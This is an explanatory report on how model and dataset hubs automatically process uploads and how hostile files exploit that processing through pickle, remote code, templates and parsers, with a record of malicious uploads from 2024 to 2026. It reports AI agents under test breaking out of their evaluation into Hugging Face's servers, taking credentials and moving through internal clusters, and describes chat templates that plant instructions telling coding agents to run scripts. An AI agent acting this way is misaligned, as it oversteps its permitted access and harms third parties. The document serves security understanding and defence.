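# How AI agents can exploit the automatic processing of uploaded models and datasets

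## What happens to a file after it is uploaded to a model or dataset hub?

A model or dataset hub is a website where anyone can publish and download machine-learning files. Researchers upload the weights of a neural network (the numbers it learned in training), the data it was trained on, and the settings other people need to run it. Any such file or bundle is called an artifact. The term also covers software packages and container images, which are programs packed with everything they need to run.

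Software on the hub's servers opens many uploaded files before any user does. It scans them for malware, identifies their format, converts them and builds previews for the web page. This process, called automatic ingestion, runs without a person reviewing the file first. The hub's own computers therefore open files from strangers, and some of these files can make the machine run code or disclose secrets.

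Hugging Face, the best-known hub, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page in late October 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), reported a million datasets, 1.5 million Spaces (web applications that people host on the hub), and about two million new repositories in the first ten months of the year. A repository is a folder that holds one model, dataset or Space, along with its history of changes.

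Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform had more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies. Hugging Face (2026) had reported 13 million users for 2025. Research institutes also rely on the platform. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its finished models there, along with training data and partly trained versions. It has nearly two petabytes of storage on the hub, and people have downloaded its files more than 50 million times since spring 2024.

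In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that much of AI research depends on. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a server that routinely processes strangers' uploads.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep programs running inside it from harming anything outside. A credential is a password, token or key that lets a person or program use a system. Programs need credentials to prove to other servers that they may read a database or write a file, and whoever takes over a program can usually use its credentials. A worker is a server process that does one ingestion job, such as producing a dataset preview.

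### A dataset, from upload to preview

Suppose a graduate student uploads a table of exam questions as a public dataset. The hub stores the files in a repository, where each saved set of changes is called a commit. According to *Malware Scanning*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation, the hub runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and each commit triggers a scan. A scan can take a few minutes. A file has no badge if its scan is unfinished or has failed. If the scanner finds something, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. The scan works as a label for people who might download the dataset, and the page mentions no rule that other processing must wait for it.

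The preview comes from a separate service, the dataset viewer. A dataset can be too large to open on request, so the service computes results ahead of time and stores them. Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes a queue of jobs, the workers that run them, and a cache, which is a database of finished results.

One job refreshes the dataset, lists its subsets and splits (portions such as training data and test data), and creates a new job for each split. Another job takes the first 100 rows of a split, enough to fill the first page a visitor sees. The heaviest job downloads the whole dataset, converts it to Parquet and publishes the converted files on the hub. Parquet is a table format that stores data column by column, which makes large tables quick to search.

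Operators can cap the number of rows a worker returns and the number of jobs one user or organization may start. These caps ration the hub's computing power but do little to limit what a hostile file could do to the worker that reads it.

Before a worker can convert a file, it has to identify what it is reading. Files in a supported format and layout need no configuration. For other files, Hugging Face's *Data Studio* explains that the uploader can add a configuration block at the top of the dataset's description file to specify which files the viewer shows and which split each belongs to. The worker therefore takes both the data and the instructions for reading it from a stranger. The agents of July 2026 got in at this stage, through a loading program and a configuration.

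Data Studio, the hub's page for browsing a dataset, relies on the converted copy. The hub converts the first five gigabytes of every dataset to Parquet unless the files are already in that format. (Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation* instead limits conversion to public datasets smaller than five gigabytes.) A bot then opens a discussion in the repository to tell the uploader that the conversion is done.

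Visitors can now page through the table a hundred rows at a time, view charts of each column, filter by value and search for a word. The search runs on DuckDB, a small database engine, according to MotherDuck's *Boosting datasets discoverability for AI using DuckDB* (2024). The server computes search results on request but takes the first rows from the cache. Longer queries in SQL, the standard database language, run in the visitor's own browser. Data Studio also now has a viewer for the logs of coding agents, which people upload as datasets. Each of these features adds another program that must process data uploaded by strangers.

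### A model, from upload to download

Model files go through the same antivirus scan, plus checks for risks specific to them. Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file can call functions while a program loads it. Hugging Face therefore extracts a list of the outside code each pickle file refers to and shows it beside the file.

Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also scan model files. JFrog's findings appear on the hub's pages, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Hugging Face says Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, catches exploits in pickle and Keras files, among others. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, which lists nine file types, says the company also scans public models every few hours on its own schedule, so companies other than the hub also run software on strangers' files throughout the day.

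The hub also needs information about a model to list it. An entry on the Models page shows the model's task, its number of parameters (weights), the date it was last updated and its number of downloads. Some of this information comes from the uploader's description and files. Reading a short description is much less risky than loading the weights, but a program is still interpreting text that an outsider wrote.

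The next step is conversion, which differs between models and datasets. Some model conversions move weights from pickle to safetensors. Unlike a pickle file, which can contain executable code, a safetensors file holds only a description of the weights and the raw numbers. The conversion software has to open the pickle file to write the safetensors file.

Other users do much of the conversion. They download a model, change its format or compress it, and publish the result under their own names, so a file may pass through several strangers' machines before it reaches the person who runs it. These copies can be more popular than the originals. In late October 2026, the Models page showed about 14,000 downloads for a text model named flint and 178,000 for a version that another publisher had converted to GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers. The practice extends to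 the largest models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, relayed Hugging Face's finding that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones.

Some models are also available for hosted inference, where a server runs the model and visitors send it requests over the web. The server loads the weights into memory and reads the settings that came with them. The server may belong to the hub or to an outside company that rents out computing. Other users download the files and load them on their own machines.

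### Whose machine opens the file, and what it can reach

| Step | Whose machine | What it can reach | Does a person review the file first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset: malware scan | The hub's | The file and the record of scan results | No |
| Dataset: detecting the format, reading rows | A worker at the hub | Dataset storage, the job queue and the cache; in July 2026, by way of its node, also cloud and cluster credentials | No |
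| Dataset: conversion to Parquet | A worker at the hub | The same, plus permission to publish files on the hub | No |
| Dataset: preview and search | The hub's; the visitor's browser for SQL | Converted copies and cached results from many datasets | No |
| Model: scans | The hub's and the scanning companies' | The file and the scan results on the hub's pages | No |
| Model: reading metadata | The hub's | The public listing | No |
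| Model: format conversion | The hub's, or another user's | Permission to write to a repository; on a user's computer, whatever that user keeps there | Only if the user who converts it looks |
| Model: hosted inference | The hub's or an outside provider's | The requests that visitors send, and the provider's network as far as the provider allows | Up to whoever runs the server |
| Either: download | The user's | The user's files, credentials and local network | Only if the user looks |

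Most entries in the third column are minimums, inferred from what each machine needs for its job. For instance, a worker that converts uploaded tables to Parquet and publishes the results must be able to write to the hub. There is stronger evidence for the dataset workers' access. In July 2026, the agents ran code on one worker and then gained control of its node, the machine that hosts it. There they collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and clusters (groups of servers managed together), which they used to move into several internal clusters over a weekend.

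According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test the agents were taking. They also read operational records tied to searches on the dataset server. They might have been able to take more than they did. The viewer also processes private datasets for customers on paid plans, so confidential files pass through the same service as strangers' uploads.

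### Why hubs automate

The volume of uploads almost rules out human review of every repository. Two million new repositories in ten months is about 6,600 a day. Spending ten minutes on each, which is too little to read much code, would take about 140 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. They would see each repository only once, but owners keep changing them, and the hub scans again at every commit.

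A hub also cannot rely on its users to inspect files first. 华尔街见闻 reported that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face in summer 2026 had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Famous models get plenty of scrutiny, but the scanners also open the files that few people download, as does the viewer for datasets.

Hubs also process uploads automatically because users want to preview and search them. Someone choosing between datasets of several hundred gigabytes wants to see a few rows before downloading one, and Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer* gives the resources needed to process large datasets as the reason for preparing results in advance. A program also has to read a table before users can search it. Safety scanning is itself automatic ingestion, since a scanner has to parse a file to judge it, although only inspecting a file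 is less risky than loading it.

### Three machines that may open a stranger's file

The oldest concern is that a hostile file will compromise the computer of whoever downloads it. If a researcher downloads and loads a hostile model, the attacker gains access to whatever that researcher's account can reach, so the damage starts with one user or company. Someone has to choose the file first, so the attacker must make it look attractive or pass it off as something familiar.

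An attacker targeting the hub's servers doesn't have to persuade anyone to open the file, because the hub routinely opens it within minutes or hours of upload, even if nobody visits the page. The same servers process files for all of the hub's users. The hub can defend them centrally by running each job in a tight sandbox with few credentials, but a mistake in that design exposes the hub and possibly its customers.

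The remaining kind of machine is an internal server at an AI lab that fetches outside files and keeps copies for the lab's own staff and systems. A common example is the package mirror, which stores software packages so that other machines don't need to contact the internet. Labs like mirrors for security reasons, because a sandbox with no internet access can still install the software it needs if it can connect to the mirror. But the mirror is then one of the few things a program in the sandbox can reach, and many machines in the lab trust what it serves. The agents of July 2026 attacked such a server at OpenAI as well as the workers at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident covers the activity against its own infrastructure in a separate chapter.

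## Why can opening a model or a dataset run code?

Many machine-learning files contain instructions for rebuilding a model or arranging a dataset, along with the numbers themselves. A program that opens one of these files follows the instructions, no matter who wrote them. When a program opens a photo, by contrast, it reads color values from the file, and the program's own code determines how to draw them.

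A hostile author can exploit four kinds of flaw in how programs open models and datasets. Some formats, chiefly pickle, let a file call functions while it loads. Some models and datasets come with program files, known as remote code, that the loading library runs. Some software runs configuration text or chat templates as code. A parser (the part of a program that works out a file's structure) may follow the file's references to other files, or mishandle memory when the file is malformed.

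The result can be disclosure, where the machine reveals data that the uploader had no right to see, such as a file containing a password. It can also be code execution, where the machine runs instructions the attacker chose. Pickle and remote code lead directly to code execution, while a parser that follows references usually causes only disclosure.

### Formats that call functions while they load

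A running program holds a trained model as a collection of linked objects, such as arrays of numbers, layers and settings. It saves the model by converting these objects into a sequence of bytes. A program that loads the model has to rebuild the objects from those bytes, which is called deserialization.

Pickle handles this with a list of instructions. Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle file as a program for a simple imaginary machine. The machine has a stack, a pile of objects that instructions add to and take from at the top. It also has a memo, a numbered store for objects it will need again. The program has no loops, conditional tests or arithmetic. The machine carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches a stop instruction. The object then on top of the stack is the result.

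Suppose a program saves the date 11 July 2026. The Python developer Storchaka (2016), in *Issue #28752*, revised the code that prepares dates for saving. It splits the year into two bytes, because a byte can only hold a number from 0 to 255, and adds one byte for the month and one for the day. The four bytes are 7, 234, 7 and 11, since 7 × 256 + 234 = 2026. The file also names Python's date class, the piece of code that makes date objects. Leaving out some bookkeeping, loading the file goes like this:

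| Instruction in the file | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the class named "date" | Imports Python's date module and finds the class | The date class |
| Add the bytes 7, 234, 7, 11 | Puts them on top | The date class; four bytes |
| Bundle the bytes | Wraps them up as the input for a call | The date class; the bundle |
| Call | Takes off both items, calls the class with the bundle and puts back what it returns | The date 11 July 2026 |
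| Stop | Hands over the top object | Empty |

The file contains only a name, not the code for handling dates, so the machine that loads the file must already have that code. According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, this is deliberate, so that programmers can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved with the old version.

By default, the machine imports any class or function the file names, and the call instruction then runs it. An ordinary Python installation includes functions that delete files, start other programs and open network connections. The pickle documentation therefore opens with a warning: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

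Early versions of Python had a partial check, in which pickle's call instruction refused functions that nobody had registered as safe. Version 2.3, released in 2003, removed the check and, according to the source comments, abandoned "any pretense that it might be safe to load pickles" from untrusted parties. Nobody had done a thorough enough security analysis, and the developers saw no use that would justify the effort. Model hubs have since created such a use, because people load pickled models that strangers have uploaded.

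Nothing inside the file can solve this problem, because whoever writes the instructions also writes any label or list of permitted functions that comes with them. A digital signature can show who made a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the maker meant no harm. Checking the finished object is too late, because the loading program makes the calls while building it. The restriction has to come from the loading program or the file format. PyTorch's restricted loading mode allows only approved functions and classes, and the safetensors format has no call instruction.

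Python includes a tool that lists a pickle file's instructions without carrying them out. Hugging Face lists the names of the outside code in each pickle file, such as "date" in the example. A name alone doesn't show whether a file is hostile, because the same function can serve a legitimate model or a malicious one, depending on how the file uses it (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *DITTO*).

Pickle data also appears inside other formats. A PyTorch model file, for example, is often an archive containing a pickle, so a file's extension doesn't reliably indicate whether it contains pickle data. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight ways of saving a model that can let an attacker inject code, including several common in scientific computing.

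ONNX's place on that list is disputed. ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks, and it limits a model to a set of predefined operations. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) says it is unlikely that an ONNX file could run arbitrary code. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) says that some ONNX operations could be abused in specific settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack.

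### Program files shipped with the model

Early neural networks used standard layers, so a list of settings was enough to describe one. Many newer models contain parts that no existing library can build. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who invents a new way to represent the positions of words. The model's weights are useless without the code that applies them, so unless the researcher shares that code, every user would have to reimplement the design.

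Loading libraries therefore let a repository include Python files. The repository for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, has such a file. If a user turns on a setting to trust the repository, the library downloads the files and runs them with the same rights as any other program on the user's machine.

The library does what the setting permits, but some users turn the setting on without having read the code or having good reason to trust its author. Siddiq and colleagues examined about 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought the setting only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository. The second mistake matters because the owner can change the code at any time, so someone who inspects it on Monday without choosing a fixed version may run different code on Friday.

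Some developers refuse to run remote code, and some benchmarks forbid it. Other developers copy the repository and edit the files by hand, but then they have to maintain that code themselves.

The assumption is even weaker on a server that processes uploads automatically. The operator decides once whether to allow remote code, and that decision then applies to files uploaded later. The same is true of the loading programs that come with some datasets, like the one in the July 2026 break-in.

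### Text that software treats as instructions

A configuration file can let an attacker run code when a program acts on the values it has read from the file. These files look safer than program files because they are plain text that anyone can read. Many use JSON, a simple notation for lists and named values. According to Python's documentation, reading untrusted JSON does not in itself let an attacker run code.

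Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and Skops, a Hugging Face project for saving simpler statistical models, both use JSON to avoid the dangers of pickle. Their designers wanted a readable description from which a program could rebuild a complete model. To rebuild the model, the loader still has to turn names in the JSON into working Python objects. The designers assumed their checks would limit those names to harmless parts of the software.

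Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in the two projects that each let a model file run code. In four, the description could lead the loader to functions that the checks should have blocked. The other two arose because the software still accepted older formats without applying the new protections to them. The maintainers have since fixed all six.

During the disclosure, Google's security team told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's safety depends on how much it can express and what the loader does with it. Whether the file looks like data or code matters much less. A JSON file that can name any function is easier to read than a pickle file but has the same weakness.

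Users may not realize this. The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models and asked how comfortable they would be loading a stranger's Keras model. The average rose from 4.5 out of 10 with the library's "safe mode" off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The researchers had just found three vulnerabilities in that mode. The sample was small and they recruited it partly through social media, but the shift is large.

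Chat templates raise a similar problem. A chat model learns from conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Anyone who runs the model has to arrange new messages in the same layout, so publishers often ship a template that does this. Conversations vary in length, and some include extra material such as tool descriptions, so the template needs loops and conditions. Publishers commonly write it in Jinja, a template language that web developers use to build pages.

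On an ordinary website, the site's developers write the template and strangers supply only the text that fills it, such as a name or a comment, so software built for such sites can trust the template. When a model comes from a hub, a stranger has written the template too. Unless the program restricts it, that template may access the Python objects around it as well as the text it is supposed to arrange.

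Template injection occurs when a program evaluates text from an outsider as instructions. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of coding assistants that attackers have trained to suggest insecure code, describes how careless use of the Jinja template engine can make a web application execute template code that an attacker controls. Software that reads a dataset configuration can have the same weakness if it fills in placeholders this way.

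### References to other files and memory errors

A large model may be split across many files, with one listing the rest. A configuration file may also name another model that this one is based on. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) found that many configuration files on Hugging Face contain an entry for fetching remote files, which an attacker could change to send users to a different repository.

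References are convenient and do little harm on the author's own laptop, since the author can already read whatever they point to. But a hub's server may be able to open files that the uploader can't, or contact internal machines that are closed to the outside world. The parser's designers assumed that a reference would point to something belonging to the model or dataset. If the software doesn't check this, it may fetch private data and include it in output the uploader can see.

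This discloses information without any hostile code, so a scanner that looks for dangerous function calls won't find any. It is also harder to notice, because reading a file and publishing a result is the server's normal work.

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can save a model as a graph of operations, and some of the standard operations read or write files. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe earlier research that misused such operations to leak files, reveal a machine's network address and run code. They consider banning the operations impractical because legitimate models need them too. Some of this can happen after loading, when somebody runs the model, so a file that loads without visible problems isn't necessarily safe.

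Memory errors come from a different goal, which is speed. Model files can run to hundreds of gigabytes, so programmers often write the software that reads them in languages such as C and C++, which give direct control over memory. A file commonly states the length of each piece of data before the data itself, and a badly written parser uses that length without checking it.

A harmless test in Python's source code shows the check a parser needs. The test contains a string whose length should be 3, but the four bytes that store the length are in the wrong order, so Python's tool reads it as 3 × 256³ = 50,331,648. The tool compares this length with the six bytes that actually follow and stops with an error. A parser without such a check could carry on into memory that holds something else. It may disclose another job's data if it reads too far, or crash if it writes too far. In some cases, an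 attacker can choose what it overwrites and so take control of the program.

Whether disclosure is less serious than code execution depends on what leaks. An attacker who learns a credential can use it to log in elsewhere, possibly to a system where running code is easy. Code execution usually gives the attacker immediate access to everything the program can reach. The two also need different precautions, because a tight sandbox can limit what hostile code does but won't stop a leak through the program's ordinary output.

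### Why machine learning kept pickle

Pickle was already part of Python when machine learning took off, and it saves almost any Python object with very little work. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between programs that read pickle files, attributes pickle's spread to this convenience and flexibility. A researcher who wants to pause an experiment needs to save more than the weights, such as settings, a record of progress and custom objects, and pickle can put all of them in one file.

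In that situation the same person writes and opens the file, often on the same machine, so the security warning hardly applies. The warning starts to matter when the researcher publishes the file. By then other people have code that relies on its original format, and converting the file takes effort and sometimes fails.

PyTorch then made the practice standard by using pickle for its own model files. Ali and Case collected 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026, and 93% of those they scanned were PyTorch models. Many PyTorch models now use the safetensors format, so this figure doesn't measure pickle use. Kellas and colleagues expect pickle to remain a risk for some years, partly because PyTorch users are familiar with it and partly because converting models to another format can cause compatibility problems.

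New versions of Python can also read every old pickle file, because Python's developers never remove an instruction from the format. When publishers convert a model to safetensors, they often leave the pickle copy in the repository for people with older software. Many people still use older software. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer releases, even after the newer ones had fixed serious flaws.

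### How common the risky formats are

Recent counts differ widely, mostly because researchers counted different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 Hugging Face repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, in March 2025 | 44.9% contained pickle files |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 Hugging Face repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, all created between July 2025 and June 2026 | 9.3% contained pickle files |
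| Siddiq and colleagues | 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, popular or not | 1.74% included code for loading the model |
| Siddiq and colleagues | 68,736 repositories on ModelScope, a Chinese hub | 4.65% included code for loading the model |

The 45% and 9% figures for pickle use, a year apart, are not directly comparable. Kellas and colleagues included old repositories that people still use, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new ones. Kellas and colleagues also judged formats by file extension alone. Qin and colleagues started from extensions, but used Hugging Face's scan results where they existed and tested the remaining files. Of the 1,266 files without a valid scan result, 580 did not need pickle. Most likely, publishers of new models have largely moved to safer formats, while many older files remain in use.

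Some of the remaining pickle files are widely downloaded. The 929 new repositories that Qin and colleagues identified held 9,544 pickle files, and the most popular file had 7.2 million monthly downloads. The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

Download totals can also overstate how often people use pickle files. Repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month in March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier. About 1.7 billion of those went to repositories that also offered safetensors, where a loading program may well have taken the safer copy. Repositories that offered only pickle accounted for a little over 400 million, which is a better guide to how often users had no alternative.

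Remote code is rarer but has grown fast. People created only dozens of Hugging Face repositories with such code each month in late 2022, but 4,898 in April 2025. Almost two thirds of the Hugging Face repositories with remote code are for generating text. The count of 36,697 repositories is somewhat rough, because the researchers identified many of them by their file names, and a repository can contain a Python file that never runs. The researchers also traced the 128,487 Python files they had collected across five hubs and found that 67,009 could run during loading.

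Template injection and parser flaws are harder to count this way because the fault is in the software that opens the file. One flawed parser can expose a server to any file written to exploit it, even if every file already on the hub is harmless.

These percentages measure the risk to users better than the risk to hubs. Someone who downloads popular new models will now encounter pickle fairly rarely. But an attacker who wants to get into a hub's server chooses the format, so whether 45% or 1% of uploads use pickle makes little difference as long as the server still opens it. The percentages matter to a hub mainly because they show how many legitimate models it would reject if it stopped accepting pickle.

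## Which malicious models and datasets have people uploaded?

Many files on model hubs could run code on the machine that opens them, but few contain code written to do harm. In 2024, researchers searched almost 900,000 models and datasets on Hugging Face and found 100 malicious ones, some of which other researchers had uploaded to test whether an attack would work. Openly criminal uploads became much more prominent in 2026, when attackers used Hugging Face to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers.

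These uploads targeted the people who download files, and most of the 2026 campaigns borrowed the name of a model that people already wanted.

### Two searches in 2024

In an early count from 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with harmful code, excluding false alarms. Most were PyTorch models. JFrog also wrote that most of the "malicious" code came from researchers and bug hunters who wanted to show that they could run a program on somebody else's machine, so the count is a poor guide to how many people meant harm. A harmless demonstration like this, called a proof of concept, might open the calculator on the user's computer.

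One model's pickle file opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The attacker's address belonged to a South Korean research network. After that model disappeared, JFrog found the same code, with different addresses, in models from an account called star23. The page for one of them warned visitors not to download it.

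JFrog suspected that researchers had uploaded these models too, but objected that researchers shouldn't publish working attack code that connects to a real machine. To find out more, its staff set up a honeypot, an isolated decoy computer stocked with fake secrets, and connected it to the attacker's server. No commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. Users had meanwhile reported one of star23's models, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog took the reports as a sign that these users were victims, but people can report a dangerous file without having run it.

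Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe a much larger search in *Models Are Codes*. They worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face, and examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, about 179 terabytes in all. Their software extracted code from the files and traced what that code did with data. Code that reads saved passwords and then contacts an outside server, for example, is more suspicious than code that does only one of these. Experienced researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

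Researchers found 91 malicious models, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used a type of Keras layer that can contain the model author's own code.

Zhao and colleagues also found nine malicious loading scripts, the programs that come with some datasets. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Another sent the user's name and a list of running programs to an outside server. Hugging Face's library ran such scripts by default at the time, though the company planned to make users give permission first.

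Only 6,578 of the datasets had a loading script, so about 1 in 730 scripts was malicious, compared with 1 in 7,800 models. This comparison makes datasets look worse than they were, because every loading script is a program, whereas many model repositories contain no code and almost a fifth of those in the study were empty.

The 100 malicious uploads in this study include proofs of concept as well as attempts at theft and remote control. Ten of the 91 models came from star23, the account that JFrog suspected belonged to a researcher. These models were labeled for research use, but Zhao and colleagues still considered them a serious threat because they connected to outside servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Careful reviewers may count such models differently, because a model can be an experiment and still endanger whoever loads it.

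The study also reports that malicious uploads became more common over time, with the highest shares in the first half of 2024. Some of that increase may not be real. Hugging Face removes malicious models when it learns of them, so a search in 2024 would have missed many of the older ones.

### Smaller finds in 2025

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models that Hugging Face's scanner hadn't marked as unsafe. The files were deliberately broken pickles that could still run code on a developer's machine, a technique ReversingLabs named "nullifAI". The uploader hadn't imitated a popular model or done much else to attract downloads, so ReversingLabs thought the models were probably tests of a new method.

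If the two models were tests, they still carried a working malicious payload. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalog of software supply-chain attacks, the code opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of hearing about them, and the developers of its pickle scanner improved how it handles broken files.

Another security company, Rapid7, found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to deliver remote access trojans, programs that give an outsider lasting control of a computer. Other malicious pickles had installed Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. Both security testers and criminals use these toolkits, so their presence alone doesn't show whether an upload was a test or an attack.

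### The campaigns of 2026

In March 2026 a pseudonymous researcher found a Hugging Face repository presented as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that the repository contained no weights, only a ten-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. None of Hugging Face's scanners had raised a warning, and some had yet to check the file.

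A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter attracted far more attention in May. OpenAI had released the real model, which finds and removes personal information in text, only a few weeks earlier. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fake had copied the real model's description. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the main change was an added instruction to run a program from the repository.

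That program appeared to load a model while it downloaded an infostealer, a type of malware that collects passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other valuable data. The infostealer also took browser cookies, which can let a thief into an account without the password or a second login check. The attack didn't need a flaw in a file format or a loading library, because users ran the program themselves. HiddenLayer, a security company, traced six more repositories with nearly identical code to another account, which had uploaded them on 24 April under names similar to those of popular models.

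In September an attacker began targeting people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are also good at mining cryptocurrency. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes an investigation by Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories disguised as small Qwen2 test models, under seven accounts.

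If the server's operator allowed remote code, the attacker's program started before any model loaded. It installed a cryptominer, which used the victim's hardware to earn money for the attacker, then disguised the miner as an ordinary system process and deleted any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version included a script that could escape from the container many operators use to isolate a program, and take over the machine running it.

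Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts. That does little to stop an attacker who can quickly open new ones, and 19 more repositories appeared within days.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a late November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for hostile chat templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. That is far fewer than the 91 from 2024, but the scan looked for different things, so the lower number isn't evidence that the hub has become safer.

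Two of the models carried a remote access trojan in a part of the file that loading software never reads. The uploader later changed their chat templates so that the models would begin their replies with a command for the user to run. The other three targeted coding agents that can run commands on a user's computer. Their templates inserted a false instruction into the conversation telling the agent to download and run a script. In both cases the template arranged text for the model as usual, and nothing escaped the software that processes the template. Düzgün notes that researchers had demonstrated malicious templates in the laboratory since July 2025.

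The uploads at the end of November barely involved AI at all. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) relayed JFrog's discovery of 3,501 Spaces that advertised cheats for video games. They led visitors to GitHub, a site for sharing program code, and from there to an installer. The one installer that JFrog analyzed contained an infostealer. A Space can serve an ordinary web page, so the attackers were using Hugging Face as free hosting on a trusted address. (Someone's AI agent also uploaded credential-stealing models that month, as ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes.)

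### Downloads are not victims

Two later reports give more dates and counts for the November models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) covers the period until Hugging Face disabled them, and *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) gives the downloads for each model.

| Campaign | How the code ran | Time online | Downloads | Evidence of victims |
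|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | Pickle | Three days before discovery | 108 | None known |
| Fake OpenAI model, May | The user ran a program | Topped the hub's trending list in under 18 hours; gone by 8 May | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | None known |
| Fake Qwen2 models, September and October | Remote code | Several weeks, in two waves; one copy was still online on 31 October | More than 32,000, of which 28,412 were for one model | Nine machines that started mining together; about $5,000 in earnings |
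| GGUF models, November | The user or an agent followed text that a chat template had added | Up to a week | 2,428 on 27 November and 2,807 a day later | None known |
| Game-cheat Spaces, November | The user ran a program | Several days; Hugging Face was investigating on 1 December | No count | None known |

The fake OpenAI model campaign had the most downloads, but that is weak evidence that it had the most victims. HiddenLayer examined the 667 accounts that had "liked" the model and found that 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name and a surname followed by three digits. Whoever created those accounts could also have inflated the download count, which would push the model up the trending list and make it look safe to real users.

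Some genuine downloads couldn't have led to an infection. The fake OpenAI model's program failed silently on Mac and Linux computers. Anyone who downloaded one of the two trojan-carrying GGUF models before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template meant to start it. Even people with the later version had to run the command that the model gave them. Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads and that fewer people may have been affected, although the post's title says the models "Reached 2400+ Victims".

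Automated systems also add to download counts. Ant Group's copy of the hub contained more than 700,000 model repositories, including malicious ones, and its software had to download them all even though nobody intended to use them. A server may also download the same model every time it restarts. Hub counts can also be too low, because they exclude downloads from other sites. Faisal reported that one of the November models was still available from Ollama, a library of models for home computers, after Hugging Face had disabled it.

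The best evidence of real victims comes from the September and October campaign. Pluto's researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. They also estimated that the attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000. Both observations are consistent with successful attacks on servers, but they don't show how many of the 32,000 downloads led to one. Antipov reports that Pluto warned against treating the download count as a count of infected servers.

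Only one of the five 2026 campaigns in the table, the small March case, used pickle. In the others, attackers got users to run a program, allow remote code or follow on-screen instructions. This fits the decline of pickle among new models, and it means that moving to safer weight formats would have prevented only the March case.

### How much a scanner's warning means

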